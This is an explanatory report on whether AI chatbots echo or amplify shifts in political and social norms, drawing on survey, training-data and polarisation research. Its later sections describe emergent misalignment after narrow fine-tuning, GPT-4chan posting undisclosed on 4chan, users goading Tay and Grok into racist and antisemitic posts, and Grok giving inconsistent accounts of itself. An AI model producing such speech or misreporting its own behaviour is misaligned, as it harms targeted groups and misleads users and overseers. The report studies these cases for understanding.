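# Whether AI language systems echo or amplify shifts in political and social norms

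## What does it mean for AI to echo or amplify a shift in norms?

Language models are computer systems that predict text, and those that do it well enough can also write, answer questions and hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on them. The models learn mostly from writing that people have put online, so when people change what they say in public about subjects such as immigration, race or gender, the change can reach the models. The models then answer questions on the same subjects for a very large audience. Some of those answers end up online, where developers gather text to train the next model.

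This circle may only reflect what people already say and accept, or it may make a change in norms larger or smaller than it would otherwise have been. Which happens depends first on where public speech gets into a chatbot.

### How a chatbot works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given a very large body of mostly online text and predicts each word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody tells the model which opinions are common, but if writers finish a sentence about refugees one way far more often than another, the model learns to give that ending a higher probability.

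After pretraining alone, a model can continue text but converses poorly. Post-training shapes how it answers, often by rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly. At this stage, developers decide the model's tone, what it should refuse, and how it handles contested questions. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints during post-training led models to summarise several positions instead of taking one. Post-training can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

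The system prompt and retrieval also shape a chatbot's replies once it is in use. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Developers can rewrite it in minutes, and Metaxa and Engler describe companies as inconsistent about disclosing these changes. With retrieval, the chatbot fetches web pages or posts while answering, so its reply draws on text the model never trained on.

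A shift in public speech can reach a chatbot slowly through pretraining or quickly through retrieval. A company can cancel the shift or add to it through post-training and the system prompt. A change in a chatbot's politics may therefore come from a change in the public's views or from a change the company made.

### Norms and polarisation

A descriptive norm is what people believe others do or think, while an injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The two often match, but they can differ. For example, someone may think that most of her neighbours want less immigration (a descriptive belief) and also that they would disapprove if she said so at a street party (an injunctive one).

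Norm-breaking speech is speech that most people in a community, at a given time, regard as unacceptable in public. Arguing for same-sex marriage, for example, once broke the norms of most Western countries and now seldom does, so the erosion of a norm is not in itself good or bad. The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of political positions that people can voice in public without others treating them as beyond discussion. When a norm against a view weakens, the window moves or widens to include it.

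Polarisation is different from a shift in norms. Ideological polarisation is growing distance between the political positions of opposed groups, and affective polarisation is growing dislike and hostility between them. Two parties can move closer on taxes while their voters grow to hate each other. Political positions can also move further apart while debate stays polite and every position stays within the range considered acceptable. Evidence that AI affects norms or one kind of polarisation is therefore not evidence about its effect on the others.

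### How norms shift without AI

Norms can shift quickly because people often misjudge what others think. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) gives the example of 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view but go along with it because they wrongly believe that most others accept it. A related idea is preference falsification, in which people misstate their preferences because of what others will think. Where either is common, news about what others really think can quickly change how people behave in public.

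Bursztyn and colleagues express this reasoning in a small model. A person with a xenophobic view gets some direct satisfaction, V, from acting on it. In public he also faces social pressure against it equal to M(1 − 2P), where P is the share of people he believes agree with him and M is the weight he gives to their approval. He hides the view whenever V is smaller than the pressure. If he thinks that 20% agree with him, the pressure is 0.6M. It falls to 0.1M at 45% and to zero at 50%, even though his own opinion hasn't changed. Past 50% the pressure reverses, and tolerant people begin to have a reason to act as though they were xenophobic.

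To test this, the researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area between August and October 2018. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, while Hillary Clinton had won the county, so the researchers could truthfully tell some randomly chosen participants about the first result and the rest about the second. Each participant could then earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. All participants were told that their decisions would be posted on a website for participants from the area. The researchers promised half of them anonymity and gave the other half reason to think their names might appear.

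Among people who read that Clinton had won, 30% took the offer in private and 20% in public. Among people who read that Trump had won, the figures were 31% and 33%. Private acceptance was nearly the same in both groups, but only those who read that Clinton had won were less likely to accept in public.

Participants' guesses about their neighbours fit this account. On average, the Clinton group estimated that 42.6% of local voters held anti-immigrant views, and the Trump group estimated 50.1%. The researchers estimate that each extra point of perceived popularity raised public donations by 2.3 points and did not raise private donations. They treat that figure as suggestive because they asked for the guesses after the donation, and donors might have inflated their guesses to justify themselves. The experiment also compares two pieces of news with each other, so on its own it cannot separate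 a Trump effect from a Clinton effect. An earlier experiment around the 2016 election helps separate them. Before the vote, people who received no news of Trump's rising popularity were less willing to donate in public than in private, and after his victory the gap closed.

A second experiment tested the people who might disapprove. The researchers gave 1,830 self-identified Democrats two dollars each to split with a stranger who had made the anti-immigration donation. The Democrats gave 78 to 81 cents on average when the donation was private, or public in an area that Clinton had won. They gave 88 cents when it was public in an area that Trump had won. That difference is modest, but only 8% gave nothing in the last group, compared with 18% to 22% in the others. Under the model, this is because a public donor in a place where the view is popular may only be going along with the crowd. The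 belief that a view is common therefore loosens the norm against it by making people more willing to express it and others less likely to punish them for doing so.

In *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, Bolet and Foos (2025) tested whether media coverage, which is constant, has a similar effect to election results, which are only occasionally in the news. Using representative samples of 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons, they played some participants audio extracts from real Sky News interviews with two extreme-right activists, Blair Cottrell in Australia and Tommy Robinson in Britain, and played others a weather report. In Britain, a third group heard the same extracts with the journalist's objections left in.

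| What listeners heard | Change in own agreement | Change in estimated public agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unchallenged interview, Australia | up 3 to 4 points | up 2 to 3 points |
| Unchallenged interview, Britain | up 3 to 5 points | up 6 points |
| Challenged interview, Britain | no change | up 2 points |

The last row matters most for norms. The journalist's objections kept listeners from agreeing more with Robinson's claims, but listeners still raised their initial estimate that 34% of their compatriots agreed with him. Whether the announcer credited the clip to Sky News or to a YouTube channel made no reliable difference to either measure.

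Private opinion did not change in the Pittsburgh study, but it did among people who heard the unchallenged interviews. Unlike an election result, an interview contains an argument, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Neither study provides much evidence about how long the effects last. For ethical reasons, Bolet and Foos corrected the activists' claims as soon as participants had answered, so they could not measure whether the effects persisted.

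### Echo and amplification

An AI model echoes a shift in norms when its output changes in the same direction as public speech, but no more than public speech has. It amplifies the shift when its output changes more than public speech has, or when its output affects people in a way that makes the original shift larger.

To illustrate the first kind, suppose a once-taboo phrase appears in 2% of public posts about immigration one year and 4% the next. If the phrase also rises from 2% to 4% in a model's answers to neutral questions, the model has echoed the shift. A rise to 8% would be amplification, and a rise to 2.5% would be damping. A model that went from 5% to 7% would have a slant, because it used the phrase more than the public did in both years. It would not have amplified the shift, because its use of the phrase and the public's both rose by two points. Many studies of political bias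 in AI measure a model only once. This can reveal a slant, but detecting amplification requires measuring both the model and the public at least twice.

Identifying the second kind of amplification requires evidence about people, because it can happen even when the output is a perfect echo. Every participant in Pittsburgh read a true statement about an election, and the choice of statement moved public donations by 13 points. A chatbot that accurately reported that a stigmatised view was more popular than its user thought could have the same effect. Accuracy therefore doesn't prevent amplification, though withholding accurate information about public opinion has obvious drawbacks too.

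Model output can also differ from public speech in ways unrelated to left and right. A model that gives everyone the same cautious middle answer might damp every shift in norms while also causing homogenisation, a narrowing of the range of views or styles that people express.

### The circle, with numbers

A feedback loop is a circle in which AI output changes public speech, and the changed speech then changes AI output. It has four links:

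1. Public text to model: a shift in what people write shows up in what the model writes.
2. Model to reader: the output changes what readers think, or what they think others think.
3. Reader to public text: readers write and speak differently, or post the model's words as their own.
4. Public text to the next model: developers train a new model on the changed text, or the current one retrieves it.

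The fourth link repeats the first, one turn later, so a full turn has three links. Each link has a number for how much of the shift passes through it, and g is the product of these three numbers.

Here is a toy example, in which everything but the arithmetic is invented. Public speech shifts by an amount s for reasons unconnected with AI. The first turn of the circle adds gs, the second adds g²s, the third g³s, and so on. So long as g is less than 1, the additions shrink and the total settles at s/(1 − g). For an original shift of 10 points, the running total looks like this:

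| g | After one turn | After two | After three | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8 | 8.4 | 8.32 | 8.3 (0.83s) |
| 0.2 | 12 | 12.4 | 12.48 | 12.5 (1.25s) |
| 0.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 (2s) |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | no limit |

At g = 0.2, the feedback loop adds a quarter to the original shift, and at g = 0.5 it doubles the shift. Once g reaches 1, each turn of the loop adds at least as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit, although a real shift in opinion is limited by the number of people left to change their minds. If g is negative, the loop makes the final shift smaller than it would have been without AI. This would happen if models' output leaned the other way after a swing in public speech.

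Because g is a product, one weak link keeps it small. Suppose the model picks up 90% of a shift in public text, the average member of the public moves by 5% of the change in the model's output, and readers carry 80% of any change in their views into what they write. Then g = 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036, and the total is 1.04s. Making the first and third links perfect would raise the total only to 1.05s. We can therefore learn little about the whole circle from strong evidence about a single link, such as an experiment in which a chatbot changes its readers' minds.

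Links can exceed 1, however. If the Pittsburgh estimate is roughly right, a one-point change in what people believed about their neighbours produced a change of more than two points in what they were willing to do in public. That happened close to the 50% mark, where the last of the social pressure disappears in the model. Further from that mark, the same news might have no effect. This is one reason a single constant g is a simplification. The formula also leaves out time, and a turn through retrieval could take hours where one through pretraining takes months.

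### How many people use chatbots for news and politics

The second link depends on how many people the output reaches. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and about a quarter used them daily. Far fewer use them for news or election information. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), also from Pew, found that 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 65% never did, and only 1% preferred to get their news that way. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% were using chatbots for election information weeks before the midterms.

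The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news had risen internationally from 7% to 10% in a year, and that 1% of people called AI their main source. Growth was concentrated in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette noted that use for news was not rising in Britain or the United States on the institute's data, whereas Pew found an increase in the United States. The two organisations word their questions differently, which may fully explain the discrepancy.

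These figures certainly depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally and 39% had used it to understand politics at least rarely. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, about 56% never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so more than 40% may sometimes do so. Pew's figure rises from 15% to 35% when it includes people who get news from chatbots "rarely". All of these counts are below half of American adults.

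Many people also read AI text without opening a chatbot. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and 77% of American adults see them at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). Most searches have nothing to do with politics, and Google switches the summaries off for some breaking news, so 77% is far too high an estimate of political reach, though the 15% may be too low.

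Those two numbers give very different totals in the toy formula. Suppose that everyone within reach moved exactly as far as the AI output did, nobody else moved, and the other links were perfect. A reach of 15% would then give a total of 1.18s, and a reach of 77% would give 4.3s. But nobody shifts their politics one for one with a search summary. If each reader moved a tenth as much, a reach of 77% would give a total of only 1.08s.

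An average across the public may still understate the effect on public text, because some people write more than others. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people overall used chatbots for news each week, compared with 16% on the far left, 15% on the far right, and 19% of those extremely interested in news. If these groups also post the most about politics, as seems likely, chatbots reach a larger share of political writing than of the population.

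## What do models learn from polarised and norm-breaking text?

A language model has to account for tone and politics as well as grammar to predict the next word well. A comment that opens with an insult usually stays hostile, and a writer who says "illegal aliens" tends to finish the sentence differently from one who says "undocumented workers". Pretraining teaches the model to predict likely words, whether or not they are acceptable.

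A pretrained model can continue text in any style that was common enough in its training data, so it has no single political style. The opening words largely determine which style it uses.

GPT-4chan is the clearest example of a model learning from norm-breaking text. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, by training it further on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for hateful and extremist content. The model then wrote like the board's users, producing racist and sexist insults, conspiracy theories and threats. In June Kilcher let it post on /pol/ without revealing that it was a model, and most of the people who argued with it or praised it didn't know. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, restricted and later disabled access to GPT-4chan.

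GPT-4chan reproduced the norms of the board it was trained on. Determining whether it went beyond them would require comparing its posts with the board's own. Commercial chatbots are trained on a far wider mix of text, so assessing them requires knowing what that mix contains.

### Toxic and partisan text in ordinary training data

Models trained on general web text can produce abuse too. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tests for this with 100,000 unfinished pieces of text, each of which a model completes 25 times. One of its measures is the probability that at least one of the 25 completions is toxic. The researchers tried to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic by continuing its pretraining on non-toxic web documents. They also trained a copy on toxic documents to see how much control this kind of training gave them.

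Models can also pick up political slant from their training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), researchers trained models further on partisan news and social media posts. Models with different political leanings then performed differently on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

Those experiments added chosen text to an existing model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, instead measured the text that developers actually use, for three families of models with public training data (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining collection and used two other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. About 5% of the documents leaned left or right. Every collection had between 1.7 and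 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They gave each collection a score of (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 0.5. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, putting each one to a model in 72 versions, 30 times per version. The average correlation between the text's scores and the models' scores was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Law and order had the weakest stance in both the text and the models' answers.

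This is good evidence that models lean the way their training text leans, but it is weaker evidence of an echo than one might conclude from the number. Each correlation is calculated from eight issues. The pretraining collections also lean almost the same way politically (their average correlation with one another is 0.96), so a model would probably match another family's text about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish causation. The correlation would also be the same if a model's stances were half or twice as strong as those in its training text, so it doesn't show whether the model dampens or amplifies them.

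The post-training data is more suggestive of amplification. Only about 2.5% of the examples used to post-train OLMo 3 were political, but among those, left-leaning examples outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to one in the first stage and 4.5 to one in the next, compared with 1.8 to one in the main pretraining collection. The first-stage examples also took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues. A developer could unintentionally strengthen a slant just by choosing examples of helpful answers.

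### How developers suppress norm-breaking speech

Developers can suppress toxic speech by filtering the text before pretraining and by training the model afterwards to refuse or to answer politely. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the text makes a chatbot less toxic and found that the two steps can work against each other.

Researchers trained a series of small models on the same amount of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They then repeated the test after several treatments. These included a written instruction to be respectful and DPO, a common form of post-training in which the model learns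 from pairs of better and worse answers. They also included steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, filtered text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
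| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was the more toxic of the two without treatment, but the less toxic after every treatment in the table. Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers, and a concept that is rare in the training text tends to share its direction with unrelated ones. When toxic text is rare, pushing the model away from toxicity therefore tends to disturb those other concepts too. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, so developers can suppress it more precisely.

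The finding has limits. The models had about a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), far fewer than a commercial chatbot has. The benefit for steering peaked when 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and shrank when the researchers added more. With simple fine-tuning on good answers, the 4chan text barely helped, as toxicity was 39.3 in the model trained on filtered text and 37.6 in the one with 10% from 4chan. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

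Even so, the experiment shows that what a model has read does not by itself determine what it writes. If hateful posts became more common online, a chatbot trained on them could become more hateful, less hateful or neither, depending on its post-training. Li and colleagues started from earlier findings that post-training suppresses toxic text by bypassing the parts of the model that produce it, without removing them, and that later training can easily undo this, even by accident.

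### Extremist answers after narrow training

Researchers accidentally produced the clearest demonstration that suppressed speech can return. Early in 2025, a team at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that was vulnerable to hackers. The examples contained no politics and did not label the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then produced text praising the Nazis, wishing for the enslavement of humans and suggesting antifreeze muffins to someone tired of her husband. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In the field, "misalignment" means behaviour that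 conflicts with human values or a developer's intentions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, about 2.1 million of them, and compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature controlled the effect more than any other. In ordinary web text, it responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the normal GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned versions.

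One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to write as many kinds of character, some of them vile. A vile character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model starts to express its other opinions too. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove nearly all of the resulting misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once somewhere between a quarter and three quarters of the data was bad.

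Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four smaller models back to the web by searching a million pages for those that activated the features most. These pages included material about fictional villains, domination and abuse, and many blogs and opinion posts on political or morally loaded subjects. Fine-tuning models on these pages mostly made them incoherent and did not reliably make them malicious, so the search results alone don't show that angry political writing teaches models to be malicious. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another AI model wrote from the same pages did produce malicious answers, in up to 10.8% of responses. The cause could be the question-and-answer format or something about AI-written text, and the second possibility would matter for models that learn from other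 models' output.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation that the model adopts an evil persona. They could largely predict which questions would produce malicious answers from how similar the original model's internal representations of those questions were to its representations of the fine-tuning examples. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which also covers larger and newer models, proposes that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Changing the pretraining text doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies the effects of online writing about AI, found that all four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one pretrained on filtered text.

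Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples unrelated to extremism can make it produce extremist speech that it normally never produces, so anyone able to fine-tune a model can undo much of its developer's work. A more extreme public is unlikely to cause the same effect, since human-written text has so far failed to trigger it cleanly. Deployed chatbots can also produce extremist speech without new training, as Grok did in July 2025 when it praised Hitler on X.

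### Are imitated partisans more extreme than real ones?

People often ask a model to write as somebody else, such as a Republican voter or a climate activist. If its imitations exaggerate these people's views by a constant factor, they also exaggerate any change in those views. Suppose imitation doubles the gap between two parties on some question. When the real gap widens from 10 points to 15, the imitated gap widens from 20 to 30, so a five-point shift becomes a ten-point shift.

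In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested how well ChatGPT could imitate respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Its average ratings of political and social groups came close to the real averages, but its answers varied less than real people's did. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the results.

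Newer models show the same narrowness. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares synthetic answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini with those of real survey respondents. On average, the most popular answer to a question accounted for 30% of human responses, 47% of Gemini's and 46% of GPT-5-mini's. The models also missed the average human answer by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), though not in a consistent political direction:

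| Question | Gemini's error | GPT-5-mini's error |
|---|---|---|
| Should government reduce income differences? | 0.48 towards yes | 0.47 towards yes |
| Do immigrants make the country a better place? | 0.27 towards worse | 0.73 towards better |
| Can most people be trusted? | 0.56 towards no | 0.49 towards yes |

Errors are measured in human standard deviations. On immigration, Gemini overstated the public's hostility and GPT-5-mini greatly understated it. Bursztyn and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment showed that people's beliefs about what their neighbours think can affect what they do in public, so errors this large could matter if users took the models' answers for public opinion.

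Bunched answers are a form of homogenisation. They don't by themselves make the parties look further apart, but they would if the imitated Democrats gathered around one stereotype and the imitated Republicans around another. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) looks for this by comparing AI partisans' answers to a standard polarisation questionnaire with those of real respondents. The questions cover how warmly someone feels towards each party and whether they think its members are honest, selfish or mean. The paper attributes polarisation in such simulations to how researchers construct the persona. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) likewise compares real partisans with AI partisans, some built from backstories and others by a rival method. Its questions extend to breaking democratic norms, such as ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges or freezing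 the social media accounts of its journalists. An exaggerated AI partisan may therefore result as much from a thin persona description as from anything the model learned about politics.

Models understate rudeness rather than amplify it. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated social network in which a model without the usual safety restrictions played the users. These users were so polite that only 0.03% of cases triggered moderation. The researchers had to tell the model explicitly that it could use insults and obscenities before it wrote enough toxic posts to study.

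The evidence of overshooting is mixed. When models imitate people, the imitations are too alike, and their average opinions can be far from the real average in either direction, but they are also too civil unless prompted otherwise. A user who asks for a typical opponent may get a stereotype that is more polite than real opponents are.

### What chatbots endorse, avoid and refuse

Imitation also shows the limits of the political positions a model will express, which *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measures by adapting the idea of the Overton window. The researchers had 27 models write short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a map with an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model wrote first as itself and then in eight extreme political roles. Another model rated whether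 each essay agreed with the proposition, disagreed, stayed neutral or was a refusal. The positions a model reached across its roles mark out its window, which the researchers express as a percentage of the whole map.

| Model | Economic position (negative is left) | Social position (negative is liberal) | Size of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
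| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |

The table shows the models' default positions, with no role assigned. Most of the 27 models leaned left and liberal, and most would go further in that direction when asked. Few would argue for authoritarian positions of either the left or the right, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. Newer models from several companies had moved further left by default, but would express a wider range of views when asked.

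The windows are rough measurements. Writing an essay in an assigned role is not the same as endorsing its argument, and a small window may mean that a model either can't or won't play the role. The audit also measures each model at only one point in time and has no matching measure of the public, so it cannot show whether the windows followed a change in public norms. Its newest model, GPT-5-mini, is no longer current.

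Real users are more likely to ask a chatbot something awkward in their own words than to ask it to be an authoritarian of the economic left. Emillie de Keulenaar (2025) studied such questions in *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, putting 526 controversial ones from Reddit forums to eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. She uses "moderate speech" to mean the careful style that companies train into chatbots, which avoids offence, aims for balance and acknowledges complexity.

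When automated moderation tools rated a question as risky, for example because it was potentially discriminatory, the models usually refused to answer or argued against its premise, and their position hardly changed. They were inconsistent on questions that were merely controversial among Reddit users. In an earlier version of the work, de Keulenaar describes answers that shifted between agnostic, diplomatic, academic and emphatic, and when the models took a position, it was not always the same one. She suggests that controversy is harder to train for because it is difficult to classify.

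This inconsistency affects the subjects that matter most for changing norms, those on which a society is still deciding what people may say. On these subjects, the same chatbot may treat a view as ordinary in one conversation and sensitive in the next, whereas post-training gives it a fairly steady response to speech that its developers already regard as unacceptable.

The limits also vary by country and over time. Noels et al. (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in six languages. They found censorship in all of them, mostly tailored to the audience in the provider's home country. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to track refusals because companies often change their rules with little explanation. The Oversight Board warns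 in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that models may be absorbing the speech restrictions of repressive governments. The pattern that concerned the board appeared in answers to users outside the countries with those restrictions, so a chatbot can apply limits on political speech to people whose own laws do not impose them.

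## How quickly can new posts and planted web pages reach a chatbot's answers?

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman and talked with people on Twitter. Tay picked up phrases from these conversations, and some users set out to teach it racist and sexist ones. Many of its offensive tweets repeated users' sentences word for word, because Tay would do this for anyone who told it to, but others did not. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay replied, "It was made up." Microsoft withdrew the chatbot after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

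Today's chatbots can pick up new material just as quickly through retrieval. Software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and any retrieved posts or web pages into one text for the model to continue, and every part of it affects which words are likely to follow. A hostile thread therefore makes a hostile reply more likely. Instructions in the system prompt can weaken that effect, if they are to distrust posts, or strengthen it, if they are to match the posts' tone.

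On X (formerly Twitter), users can summon Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, by tagging it in a public post. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a thread about a mass shooting in Toronto. A user asked how easily a criminal could get an illegal gun in Ontario, and Grok drew part of its answer from X users' posts about police enforcement.

### Grok in July 2025

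*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two sudden changes in Grok's political replies that xAI had to explain in the first half of 2025. In February, Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

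Musk wanted Grok's politics to change. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The timeline below, in US Eastern time, combines Czopek's account with xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
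|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| By 6 July | xAI's published instructions tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if well substantiated |
| 8 July, about 2 a.m. | A code update brings old instructions back into use |
| 8 July, during the day | Grok posts antisemitic remarks, praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
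| 8 July, about 6 p.m. | The code update has been live for 16 hours when xAI disables Grok's replies |
| 8 July, about 7 p.m. | Grok's account announces that xAI is removing the posts |
| 9 July | Musk calls Grok "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and blames the code update |

The antisemitic posts came after a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the "problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler, then described rounding people up and putting them in camps. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

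### Was it the instructions, the code or the model?

NPR linked the posts to the published instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on 8 July. Edits to the system prompt can change the political slant of Grok's answers. A New York Times test, reported by The Decoder, found that by 11 July xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The change was clearest on government and the economy, while answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described complaints about the new instructions, including one about a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

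But a move to the right on economic policy is very different from praise for Hitler. The instruction had also been in place for about two days before the worst posts. *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, from The Decoder, notes that xAI's revised prompt still included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. If that instruction alone were enough to cause the posts, similar ones should have appeared earlier and returned afterwards.

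xAI blamed the old instructions that its code update had brought back. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post in its reply, and to answer engagingly, as a human would. According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were extremist. The company says it identified them through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes.

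This fits the timing much better and explains why users found Grok so easy to provoke. It is less clear why Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting, as Engadget reports. xAI called the instructions "deprecated", which suggests that it had used them before, presumably without this result. Something else may therefore have contributed, possibly the published instruction, which closely resembles the restored line about political correctness. The distinction between "the code" and "the instructions" is also less clear than it sounds, since the code caused the problem by adding instructions. Outsiders can check little of this, because xAI publishes its system prompts but discloses little about its training data or methods.

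The company also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). But Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts didn't surprise him, because developers first train language models on unfiltered online data. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok's training data included posts from X. An instruction to copy a thread's tone can only produce text that the model is able to write, so training must be part of the explanation. Training doesn't explain the timing, though, because Grok 3, the model that praised Hitler, had been answering users long before 8 July.

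These explanations are compatible. Training made the posts possible, hostile threads made them likely, and Grok's restored instructions were to follow the threads. Testing other companies' models with the same instructions and threads would help show how much the posts depended on Grok's training.

Grok's explanations of itself deserve little weight. On 8 July the reason it gave was "an earlier model iteration", but CBS News reported that xAI released Grok 3's replacement only after the posts. When X briefly suspended Grok's account that August, it gave users several different reasons, according to The Standard's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. Musk said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

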